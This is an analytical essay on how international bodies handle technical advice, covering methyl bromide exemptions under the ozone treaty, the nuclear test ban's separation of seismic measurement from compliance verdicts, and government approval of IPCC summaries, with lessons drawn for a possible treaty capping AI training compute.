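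The parties then approved 5,356 tonnes for the United States. Campaign groups said this was 23% more than the committee had advised, which is consistent with the committee's figure of 4,339 tonnes in the official tables. The committee had proposed cutting the American request by 2,076 tonnes, and the parties restored 1,017 of those, or about half. The US Environmental Protection Agency later allowed only 4,813.5 tonnes, according to *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008*, an article in the pest-control trade magazine PCT. That was still 11% more than the committee had advised.

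The committee's figure may have been too high. Under Decision IX/6, the parties should permit new production only where stocks fall short, but the committee left stocks for the parties to consider. American companies held stocks of 9,974 tonnes in 2005, more than twice what the committee recommended for 2008. Some of this was probably for exports or quarantine work, and the government did not own it, so nobody could simply subtract it from the request. An independent count of the usable stocks might still have justified a larger cut.

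### How the exemptions disappeared

The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) contains the official record of requests and approvals. The figures below are in tonnes.

| Year of use | US request | Approved for US | Approved for all developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,754 | 9,553 | 16,050 |
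| 2007 | 7,418 | 6,749 | 9,161 |
| 2008 | 6,415 | 5,356 | 6,990 |
| 2009 | 4,958 | 4,262 | 5,255 |
| 2011 | 2,388 | 2,055 | 2,343 |
| 2013 | 692 | 562 | 611 |
| 2016 | 235 | 235 | 270 |

The United States received no exemption after 2016. Developing countries received exemptions from 2015 through 2023, but never for large amounts. For 2025, the parties approved 2.85 tonnes of methyl bromide for strawberry plants in Canada. In June 2025, Canada's regulator cancelled the use of the gas on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025). The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the last nomination arrived in 2025 and that none came in 2026.

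Politics clearly overrode expertise in 2006, but the American government gained only about a year from it. The parties approved less for the United States for 2009 than the committee had recommended for 2008.

It is harder to show that the committee's published recommendations caused the long decline. Until 2016 the parties never cut an American request by as much as a fifth, so most of the decline came from the government asking for less each year. The committee probably contributed to this, because it used the latest approved amount as its benchmark, and a government that asked for more had to explain why in a process its competitors could follow. But European countries also restricted the gas through their own laws, and some growers were using up old stocks, which made the exemptions fall faster than actual use.

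The best evidence that the reviews mattered comes from the uses of methyl bromide that countries don't have to request. The treaty exempts quarantine and the treatment of goods before shipment without yearly nominations, and countries still used about 8,000 tonnes for these purposes in 2024. They may need the gas for a long time to control some quarantine pests, but the panel says that several alternatives for treating goods before shipment are at least as effective, and safer. Pre-shipment use continues despite these alternatives, while the uses that governments had to justify every year have ended.

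### A request to train one large model

Suppose an AI agreement caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a government asks to let a company use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train one model for designing antibiotics. Under the ozone procedure, the government would carry the burden of proof, although the company would have to supply most of the evidence. Market disruption would be a bad test to copy, because a government that hosts a large developer could always say that holding it back would disrupt a market, and the experts would have no power to question the claim. The essential-use test is stricter, because the government would have to show that the model is necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society.

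The methyl bromide committee counts any practice that can replace the gas as an alternative. An AI committee could define alternatives just as broadly, including a smaller model under the cap, a set of specialised models, an existing large model or laboratory screening without AI. Deciding which alternatives are available would be harder. Under the ozone rules, availability depends on whether users can get enough of an alternative, taking legal restrictions into account. If a national regulator has not approved a substitute and nothing else is feasible, the committee should recommend an exemption. Under the same rule, a government could ban a foreign company's model and then request an exemption because its own companies had no alternative. Drafters could prevent this by requiring the committee to ignore any barrier that the requesting government created.

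Evidence would also be scarcer. The methyl bromide committee could point to strawberry fields in Spain where growers had already switched to alternatives, but nobody will have trained the model that a company is asking permission to train. The company could train smaller models under the cap and use the trend in their results to argue that no permitted model would be good enough. Such projections are uncertain, and a committee that gave applicants the benefit of the doubt, as the ozone experts did at first, would approve most ambitious projects.

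An AI committee would also have to judge how dangerous each exemption would be, which the ozone criteria do not cover. A tonne of methyl bromide that reaches the air does the same damage whether it came from a tomato field or a flour mill, so the ozone committee does not need to rank uses by danger. But a model that designs antibiotics might also help someone design a toxin, so the AI committee would need capability evaluations of similar models and a plan for testing and securing the new one.

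Mistakes about AI would also be harder to correct. The extra 1,017 tonnes in 2006 did limited harm, and the parties approved less the following year. But the parties to an AI treaty cannot take back a dangerous model once someone has copied it. They might therefore allow themselves to approve less than the experts recommend but never more, and treat "unable to assess" as a refusal.

For methyl bromide, the panel publishes the quantity requested, the amount it recommends, its reasons and any dissent. An AI committee could do the same with the compute requested, the model's purpose and the alternatives considered, while keeping training methods and security arrangements secret. The technology panel worked this way when Canada asked it to evaluate a patented technology for destroying unwanted chemicals. The government submitted both confidential and non-confidential information, and the panel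 published its assessment.

The timetable would have to change for AI. The United States submitted its exemption request for 2008 in January 2006, according to the EPA's *2008 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*. Few AI developers could say two years ahead how much compute a particular model will need. An AI committee would probably have to accept requests throughout the year, and the parties would need a smaller body to decide on them between annual meetings.

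## How the nuclear test ban separates measurement from verdicts on compliance

The methyl bromide committee recommends how many tonnes governments should allow, but technical staff under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty have a much narrower role. They report where and when the ground shook, how strongly, and how closely the shaking resembled that of an earthquake. Only governments may conclude that somebody tested a nuclear weapon. Part of this arrangement has not been put into practice because the treaty is still not in force.

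### Twenty years of rehearsals

The separation is older than the treaty. In 1976, on a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, most of them seismologists nominated by governments. Governments had argued since the 1950s about whether anyone could verify a ban on underground tests. The group's task was to work out how countries could exchange seismic data, not to settle that argument or negotiate a ban. It designed a system in which international centres would collect and process the data, and each government would decide for itself what had caused an event.

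The group then tested the design. In a 1984 trial, seismologists in 37 countries measured signals at their own stations and sent the figures over the network that weather services use. In the second trial, in 1991, participants exchanged full recordings, which four experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington processed. Reconciling the four centres' versions of each day's events was slow. A third trial, with a single data centre near Washington, began in January 1995. By then governments had been negotiating the treaty for a year, and they adopted much of the group's design.

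Scientists from rival blocs agreed on how to measure nuclear tests long before their governments agreed on a ban. It probably helped that nobody had asked the scientists to judge whether countries were complying.

### From a tremor to a bulletin

When complete, the monitoring system will have 337 facilities: 170 seismic stations, 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that listen for very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere, 11 that listen for explosions in the oceans, and 16 laboratories. As of February 2026, the CTBTO had certified 307 of them (CTBTO, 2026).

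The 50 primary seismic stations send data continuously to the International Data Centre in Vienna, and the other 120, the auxiliary stations, send data at its request. The host states own and operate the stations, and the organisation pays to authenticate the data so that a government can't alter them without being detected. A government can still switch a station off. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test range, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data, and a Russian deputy foreign minister pointed out that supplying them was voluntary.

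At each seismic station, software compares the strength of the last second or so of shaking with the average over a longer period, and records a detection when the ratio passes a set value. Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Combining their recordings cancels some background noise, so a 16-sensor array can in theory pick up signals four times weaker than a single sensor can.

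A detection at one station may come from a passing lorry. The centre's computers therefore look for a place and time of origin that would explain detections at several stations. They do this in three rounds as more data arrive, and each round produces an automatic list. Analysts check the third list by hand, removing false events, correcting locations and searching for events the software missed. Kitov (2026) reports in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that about 60% of the events in the analysts' Reviewed Event Bulletin come from the third automatic list, so the analysts find the rest by other means.

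The International Data Centre's bulletin still omits many small seismic events. Kitov estimates that, for a region of western China and its surroundings, it is complete only down to about magnitude 4. He can find additional events below that by searching the recordings for signals that closely match earlier ones from the same spot. In past experiments, this technique, followed by analysts' review, added 50–70% more events that met the centre's standards for the bulletin. If the bulletin lists no event, that is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

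### Telling an earthquake from an explosion

The centre also produces a screened bulletin. Software scores every event against standard criteria and marks those that look natural, or man-made but not nuclear, so that governments do not have to examine thousands of ordinary earthquakes.

Depth is the simplest criterion. Nobody has buried a bomb more than a few kilometres down, so an event that clearly began 50 kilometres below the surface was not a test. For shallow events, the most useful criterion compares two measures of size. Body-wave magnitude (mb) comes from fast waves that travel through the Earth's interior, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from slower, longer waves that travel along its surface. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault that may be kilometres long, which generates strong surface waves. An explosion pushes outwards from a small space in a fraction of a second and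 puts much less of its energy into surface waves.

Take an earthquake and an explosion that both have an mb of 5.0. The earthquake might have an Ms of about 5.0 as well, and the explosion an Ms of about 4.0. One version of the rule draws the line at

Ms = mb − 0.64

which for these two events is 4.36. The earthquake lies well above the line, so the software screens it out. The explosion lies below the line and stays on the list.

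An event stays on the list if the software cannot show that it was natural, which does not mean that the centre thinks it was an explosion. The software screens out an event only if it is above the line by more than the likely measurement error. Some earthquakes also stay on the list, and the surface waves from small events are often too weak to measure.

The rule has also needed correction. North Korea's 2009 test had an mb of about 4.5 and an Ms of about 3.6. The centre's original formula, Ms = 1.25 mb − 2.20, put the line for an event of that size at an Ms of about 3.4, so the test fell slightly on the earthquake side, though within the margin of error. Seismologists at Britain's Blacknest research centre later proposed the line used in the example above, which keeps the 2009 test clearly on the list. If the treaty had made the first formula a legal test of guilt, correcting it would have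 meant renegotiating the treaty's definition of a violation. Because the formula only sorts events for people to review, it could change as seismologists learned more.

### Who decides what happened

Paragraph 18 of the protocol's first part, under which the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", leaves the verdict to governments. In practice, a national data centre, often part of a geological survey or a defence laboratory, studies the bulletins and raw recordings and advises its own government. It can also use any other evidence that government has, such as satellite images, intercepted messages or recordings from its own seismic stations.

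The same protocol, as published by CTBTO, helps governments without a strong team. A government can have the data centre apply the government's own screening criteria to every bulletin, free of charge. It can also ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of a particular event, and include its own data in the request. The results count as the requesting state's product, although every other party can see them. A small country can therefore use the organisation's seismologists without the organisation having to endorse their findings.

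The test ban separates measurement from verdicts on compliance more than comparable treaties do. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, point out that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency must report non-compliance to the agency's director-general, and that the chemical weapons treaty's secretariat must tell its executive council about doubts over compliance. The test ban's staff have no equivalent duty. But the test ban organisation gives all its monitoring data to every party, whereas the atomic energy agency may not pass on the information it gathers under its safeguards agreements.

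### Asking for an explanation, then for an inspection

A party that suspects a test should, where possible, first try to clear the matter up with the accused state, though it may skip this step and request an inspection. It has three formal ways to seek clarification. It can ask the accused state directly, and that state then has 48 hours to answer. It can ask the organisation's director-general for relevant information held by the staff. Or it can ask through the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected governments. The council must pass on the question within 24 hours, the accused state has up to 48 hours to answer, and the council must forward the answer within another 24. If the party finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more and then call a council meeting.

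The only purpose of an inspection is to clarify whether a nuclear explosion took place. A government can base its request for one on the monitoring system's data, its own technical intelligence, or both. During the negotiations, some states wanted to exclude national intelligence because only a few countries have much of it and others cannot check it, but they did not succeed. The treaty text in FAS's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* sets a fast timetable.

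| Time after the request | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The director-general acknowledges the request |
| 6 hours | The accused state receives it |
| 24 hours | All other parties receive it |
| 96 hours | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days | Inspectors arrive in the country |

An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 governments can stop an inspection by abstaining. The negotiators did make inspections somewhat easier to approve than the council's other decisions of substance, which need two-thirds of the members, or 34 votes. But North America and Western Europe together hold only ten seats, so a request from the United States would need at least 20 votes from other regions, many of them from governments with little seismological expertise of their own.

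Once an inspection has started, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of the approval and continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. Drilling, the most intrusive step, needs a separate majority vote. No more than 40 inspectors may be in the country at once, except during drilling, and none may be a citizen of the accused or the accusing state. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. The search may last 60 days, and the council can extend it by up to 70 more.

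The inspectors then report what they found and how far the inspected state cooperated, and they can attach differing observations, but they do not rule on whether the state broke the treaty. The council reviews the report and considers what to do. The conference of all the parties can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures, and either body can take the case to the United Nations. The council can also punish a state that makes a frivolous inspection request, for instance by suspending its right to make more.

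The treaty is not yet in force because it still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States and China. Until it has them, there is no Executive Council to vote, no 48-hour deadline for an answer, no right to inspect and no conference that can suspend a state's rights.

The organisation practises inspections anyway. From 10 October to 20 November 2026 it ran a mock inspection in the Erongo Region of Namibia, shipping in about 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). It had held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) that about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in Namibia. One team played the inspectors,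 another the suspected state, and others the governments that had asked for the inspection. The exercise tests whether inspectors can find planted evidence and cope with an uncooperative host, but it can't test whether 30 governments would vote to send them.

### North Korea's six tests

North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006, 2009, 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The monitoring system detected all six tests. The organisation measured the first at a magnitude of about 4.1 and the last at about 6.1, which means the last test's seismic waves were roughly a hundred times larger.

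Seismic waves can show that an explosion probably took place, but not that it was nuclear. The best evidence of that is radioactive gas, especially xenon, which leaks slowly through rock and drifts with the wind. Xenon from North Korea's 2006 test reached a station in northern Canada about two weeks later. After the 2009 test, the monitoring network found none. In 2013, a station in Japan detected xenon 55 days after the explosion, and the ratio of two xenon isotopes was consistent with a nuclear reaction at about the time of the explosion.

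The organisation's heads chose their words accordingly. On the day of the 2013 test, Tibor Tóth described an event with explosion-like characteristics in roughly the same place as the two earlier tests. In January 2016 his successor, Lassina Zerbo, spoke of an unusual seismic event and said what it would mean if confirmed as a nuclear test. By February 2026 the organisation referred to six tests without qualification, but described them as tests that North Korea had "conducted and declared".

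The CTBTO's heads speak more freely about policy. In June 2022, when reports suggested that North Korea might test again, Floyd publicly urged the country to renew its 2018 promise to stop testing (CTBTO 2022). He can campaign against testing in general, as long as he leaves it to governments to say that a particular event was a test.

Caution did not noticeably slow governments down. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the 2006 test, before the xenon had reached Canada. But these cases were easy, because North Korea announced its tests and nobody with influence wanted to claim they were earthquakes. They hardly show how the separation would hold up when a powerful state denies having tested.

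### The disputed tremor of June 2020

A harder case arose on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes of TNT and had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its commitments as a signatory of the treaty. China's foreign ministry called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, as President Trump had said in October 2025 that it would.

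The organisation replied the same day. According to CTBTO (2026), its network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding. The organisation also said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb.

Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna cited the statement in rejecting the American charge (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The statement described the data accurately, but the alleged test may well have been too small to detect, in which case the lack of a detection is little evidence that it didn't happen.

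On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said the event had occurred at 09:18 UTC with a magnitude of 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site had recorded it. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion", according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Floyd then issued a second statement, saying the network had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at the time Yeaw gave. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that nobody could say with confidence what had caused them from these data alone.

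Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the organisation first reported no explosion-like event and then, eleven days later, two events of unknown cause. The statements do not contradict each other, since an event can be too weak to classify and still leave a trace. The likely explanation is that the two small events, at 09:18, were not in the bulletin. Kitov found only one event listed near Lop Nur that day, at 10:38 with a magnitude of 3.87, which he considers too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test. Staff who searched the bulletin for a test "on 22 June" would therefore have found nothing suspicious, while staff who had an exact minute could check the raw recordings. Even so, the first statement would have been better if the organisation had said plainly that the network could have missed a test of a few tonnes, or a larger one in a cavity.

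Outside experts at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, could not confirm or refute the allegation either. They found that the waves that compress the rock were strong compared with those that shake it sideways, which can indicate an explosion, but small earthquakes can look the same when only one good station has recorded them. The signal was also much smaller than those from ten known tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, which had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to RCTWG (2026), an earthquake and tsunami safety group in northern California.

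Osugi reports that NORSAR put the apparent yield at 3 to 15 tonnes. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in hard rock like that at Lop Nur could reduce a test's apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. Multiplying the two ranges would give a true yield of 60 to 600 tonnes. The American account is therefore physically possible, but a small earthquake is also possible, and the public seismic data don't favour the American account strongly enough to justify Yeaw's confidence.

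Satellite images did not settle whether China had conducted a test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no signs of one on that date, but a state that decoupled a test to muffle its seismic signal would presumably have hidden the work above ground too. The United States may have unpublished intelligence. The Polish foreign-policy institute PISM (2026) notes that without that intelligence, nobody can rule out a misreading, a large conventional explosion, or an experiment that was legal because it produced no nuclear chain reaction.

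If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have demanded an answer from China within 48 hours and then asked for an inspection, but the limit on the inspection area would have caused trouble. The two locations that the organisation gave are almost 60 kilometres apart, and a single inspection area can be no more than 50 kilometres across, so it could not have covered both. By Osugi's reckoning, they were also well over 100 kilometres from the test site. American officials would have had to decide where to look, perhaps using secret evidence, and then persuade 29 other governments to approve the inspection, or 30 if the United States had no vote in its own case. By 2026 an inspection would have been much less useful, because the short-lived radioactive gases that inspectors look for would have decayed long before.

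### What the separation buys, and what it costs

The usual argument for the separation is that rival powers will accept an organisation that only measures. The 2020 dispute gives this some support. China cited the organisation's first statement, the United States did not publicly attack the second the way it attacked China, and Russian experts were in Namibia nine months later. But there is no way to test whether these states would have accepted an organisation that issues verdicts. States may also stay because membership gives them free data useful for tsunami warnings and is little burden while nobody can inspect them.

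A stronger argument for the separation is that it protects the staff from political pressure. Floyd and his colleagues may not take instructions from any government, and governments promise not to try to influence them. That promise is easier to keep when a seismologist's findings can embarrass a government but the staff can't rule that it broke the treaty. If the staff had to decide whether China had cheated, the United States and China would have good reason to fight over every senior appointment. Staff who expected that fight might start to soften their measurements, which would be worse than not having a verdict from them.

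The separation is tolerable because every party can get the raw recordings, so foreign seismologists can check a government's false account of an event against the same evidence. This works only for explosions above a certain size. The organisation's figure of 500 tonnes describes what the network can identify as consistent with a test. Chalmers and Wingo cite a US National Academies estimate that a cheat would have to stay below about 100 tonnes to be 90% sure of escaping the seismic network. The network may be able to detect much smaller explosions near known test sites, where seismologists have recordings of earlier ones for comparison. For an AI panel, too, the value of shared data would depend on what its instruments could not detect.

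Separating measurement from verdicts has two main drawbacks. Governments without their own experts have the same data as everyone else, but when two powers disagree about what the data mean, those governments will often have to decide which power to believe. Chalmers and Wingo add that a state with secret evidence may be unwilling to share it, and that others may not trust or understand it if it does. The problem would be most acute in the Executive Council, where governments with no experience analysing seismograms would have 96 hours to decide whether to send inspectors.

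The other drawback is that nobody has to reach a conclusion. A council member can abstain, a government can call the evidence inconclusive indefinitely, and the organisation cannot embarrass either of them by publishing its own finding. This mattered less in the 2020 case, because even staff with full authority to issue a verdict would have had only two faint signals and no explanation for them. An inspection might have supplied the missing evidence. The rule on final judgement would do more harm if the evidence were strong and governments found it inconvenient to say so.

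The treaty allows ways to reduce that harm without asking the staff for a verdict. When a party requests an inspection, the director-general must send the council any further monitoring data on the event and can add anything else he considers relevant. Any party can also ask the centre's experts to analyse an event, and all the others then see the results. By asking, one government could give the council a careful technical account before it votes.

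## How governments approve the IPCC's wording, and what the climate treaty does with it

IPCC scientists must seek governments' approval for the wording of the Summary for Policymakers, the part of their work that most people read. Delegates from about a hundred governments go through it sentence by sentence, with the authors in the room. The staff of the test ban organisation do not seek such approval for their bulletins.

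### From outline to final draft

The IPCC's rules set out the procedure (IPCC (2018)). A report begins with a scoping meeting, where scientists, officials and observers draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to proceed, and agree on the outline, schedule and budget. The outline is little more than chapter titles and bullet points, but governments argue over it because it determines what the report will cover. De Pryck, who observed IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022, reports in *Governmental Approval* that some governments have objected even to the term "fossil fuel".

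Three working groups write the main reports: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation (cutting emissions). Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. Each working group's elected officers choose among the nominees and can add experts nobody nominated. The authors assess published research and do no new research for the report. More than 700 authors produced about 8,000 pages for the sixth assessment, which ran from 2015 to 2023, according to *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026).

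Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the first draft. Governments and experts then have at least eight weeks to comment on the second. The authors must answer the comments and describe competing views that have significant scientific support. Once governments have accepted the report, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' responses, so readers can trace how a passage changed.

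### Approving a summary and accepting a report

The leaders of each working group draft its summary with a small team of authors, and governments comment in writing. Governments then meet for about a week to approve the summary. The chair puts a sentence on the screen, delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether each change is consistent with the full report. If a few delegations disagree, they talk it over with the authors in a corner of the room. Larger disputes go to a contact group chaired jointly by a delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A sentence passes once nobody objects. If governments cannot agree, they can record the disagreement or delete the sentence.

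The authors have no formal veto, but De Pryck thinks governments could not change a statement against the authors' will without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. The authors have sometimes used this leverage. In 2014, they threatened to resign when delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the synthesis report, which combines the findings of the working groups. The delegates found a compromise the next day.

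Governments accept the full report as a whole, without negotiating its sentences. Acceptance means they agree that the report is comprehensive, objective and balanced. Its cover must carry the words "not approved in detail". The chapters remain the authors' responsibility. After the session, the authors may have to change a chapter to match the approved summary, but they must list each change in writing.

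### What "very likely" means

IPCC authors use two scales to say how sure they are. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. Likelihood is a probability, which authors give when they can quantify a result.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
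| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

In 2007, the physical science summary concluded that the increase in greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. During the approval session, China and Saudi Arabia proposed removing "very" or qualifying it (Hughes, *The Politics of Approval*, 2024). Removing the word would have raised the stated chance that the finding was wrong from at most 10% to as much as 34%. The word stayed, and in 2013 the authors and governments strengthened the wording to "extremely likely". The 2023 synthesis summary opens by stating that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023*, 2023).

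A fixed scale makes it harder to weaken a finding quietly. If the draft had used "probably", a delegate could have suggested "may well have", and nobody could have said how much the meaning had changed. The scale works best where scientists have long records and tested models, as they do for temperature. Estimating probabilities without such data is much harder, and an AI panel would often have to do it.

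### What governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the draft mitigation summary. This is the best-documented case of governments removing material. They were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement at the time, and the central dispute was who would have to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set binding targets only for developed countries. Figures sorted by income would have drawn attention to fast-growing emissions in countries without targets, and several of those countries objected.

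A contact group met over three days and failed to agree, so governments deleted the figures and the accompanying text. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) count three in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They also found that the section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233. One disputed paragraph was about how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Some of the summary's authors complained afterwards that they had produced a summary by policymakers rather than for them.

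The deleted material remained in the full report, which far fewer people read. The authors Hughes interviewed assumed that hardly anyone except reviewers, colleagues and students reads a whole chapter.

Cuts on this scale are unusual. Mach and colleagues compared the drafts and final versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, and all eight grew, by 17% to 53%. They also classified 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts. IPCC authors had made 598 of them before the approval session, after reading governments' written comments, mostly to make the text clearer, more rigorous or better explained. The other 288 came during the session and more often added examples or made the text more relevant to policy.

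These results are only partly reassuring. The researchers classified the changes themselves, in a summary they knew well, and one of them, Christopher Field, had been an IPCC officer. Added length can also make a summary worse. The 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval, which leads Hughes to suspect that some governments wanted it to be hard to use. The study's figures also show that governments cut text on politically sensitive subjects. They deleted an entire box from the 2014 synthesis summary about the climate convention's objective of preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate.

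Governments can still approve contested findings. In 2013 the scientists who wrote the physical science report wanted its summary to include the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a given level. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea reached the summary. The scientists had expected these objections from rumours and review comments, and had prepared their chapter with them in mind. Governments approved the passage last, and by Mach and colleagues' count the findings on cumulative emissions had grown from 145 words to 275.

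The carbon budget was easier to defend than the income figures because it rests on a nearly linear relationship between emissions and temperature, which an opponent would have had to dispute on scientific grounds. Countries can be grouped in many defensible ways, and the science did not require the grouping used in the figures. An AI panel should expect the same problem. Governments might approve a statement that models of a certain size can help a novice make a pathogen, but still delete a chart showing which countries host the developers of those models.

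Participation in these sessions is also very uneven. In the three working-group sessions of the sixth assessment, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Most countries that attend synthesis report sessions send an average of one delegate, who cannot be in the main hall and a contact group at the same time.

### The case for letting governments in

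Defenders of approval argue that a government cannot easily disown words it has agreed to. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had "full ownership" of the latest report because they had approved it. Buck and colleagues observe that delegates to the climate negotiations do not usually question the approved conclusions, which saves a lot of time. Negotiators from oil-exporting countries can fight over who should cut emissions, but they cannot credibly reopen the debate about whether humans are warming the planet. Campaigners also cite the summaries as evidence when they sue governments.

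Governments may still refuse to act on a finding they have approved. In Bali in 2007, negotiators considered a table from that year's mitigation report showing how developed and developing countries could share the work of cutting emissions. The table shaped the discussion, but the negotiators rejected its approach.

### How 1.5°C entered the Paris Agreement

The 1992 climate convention does not define "dangerous" interference. In 2010 its parties agreed to keep warming below 2°C above pre-industrial levels. Small island states had campaigned for a lower limit because they expected 2°C of warming to threaten their survival, so the parties also agreed to review whether the limit was adequate and to consider lowering it to 1.5°C.

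As part of the review, governments held a structured expert dialogue between 2013 and 2015. Negotiators questioned IPCC authors and other scientists directly, in sessions where nobody had to agree on a text. The dialogue's final report, published in 2015, concluded that governments should treat 2°C of warming as an upper limit and try to stay well below it, rather than regard it as safe. It also acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

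That December, in Paris, governments agreed to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Keating (2026), in a *Q&A* for the climate news site Carbon Brief, notes that the IPCC's fifth assessment, of 2013–2014, has received credit for informing this goal. But most of the research on 1.5°C came later, and Hughes cites work showing that scientists had taken little interest in it as a target before Paris. After setting the goal, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which appeared in October 2018.

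The special report projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C, the latter with very high confidence. It also estimated that the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 to stay at 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, compared with about 25% for 2°C.

A biologist can estimate what happens to the reefs, and an economist can estimate what the faster cuts would cost. Governments must decide whether saving some of the reefs, and perhaps some inhabited atolls, is worth that cost. Damage also increases gradually with warming, so the evidence does not show that danger begins at 1.5°C. Governments chose that number because the islands pressed for it, the evidence in the dialogue had undermined the idea that 2°C was safe, and a two-part goal let countries with different interests sign.

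### Whether to "welcome" a report

A government can join in approving a summary without endorsing every finding. Governments approved the special report's summary by consensus, but the United States, under President Trump, then had a statement added to the meeting's record saying that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings.

Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused. According to De Pryck, they worried that others would use a welcome to demand stricter action. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than its findings, and invited countries to make use of it.

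Pachauri's claim about ownership was too strong, because a government can approve a sentence and distance itself from it almost at once. But approval probably did narrow the argument in Katowice, where the four countries fought over a verb and did not try to reopen the summary itself. This helps a treaty whose parties would otherwise dispute the facts at every meeting, though it does not oblige any party to change a control measure.

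### The dispute over the seventh assessment

Since 2024, governments have been unable to agree when the IPCC should publish the three working-group reports of its seventh assessment, which began in July 2023. In January 2024, they considered a request made under the climate convention to time the reports for the second global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's regular review of collective progress, which ends at a conference in late 2028. They agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029, after the working-group reports, but could not settle the dates for those.

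Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this, as Basu (2026) explains in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*. They say a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour, make reviewing easier and let more countries take part.

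Some of the fossil-fuel producers among these governments may be obstructing, but there is evidence for the point about reviewing. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, almost a third of the developing and transition countries that replied had not carried out a government review of any report from the third or fourth assessments, compared with an eighth of the developed ones. The IPCC did not choose authors for the current reports until August 2025, so finishing in 2028 would leave them less than three years.

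In October 2026, governments met in Addis Ababa and narrowed seven proposed schedules down to four, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
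| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

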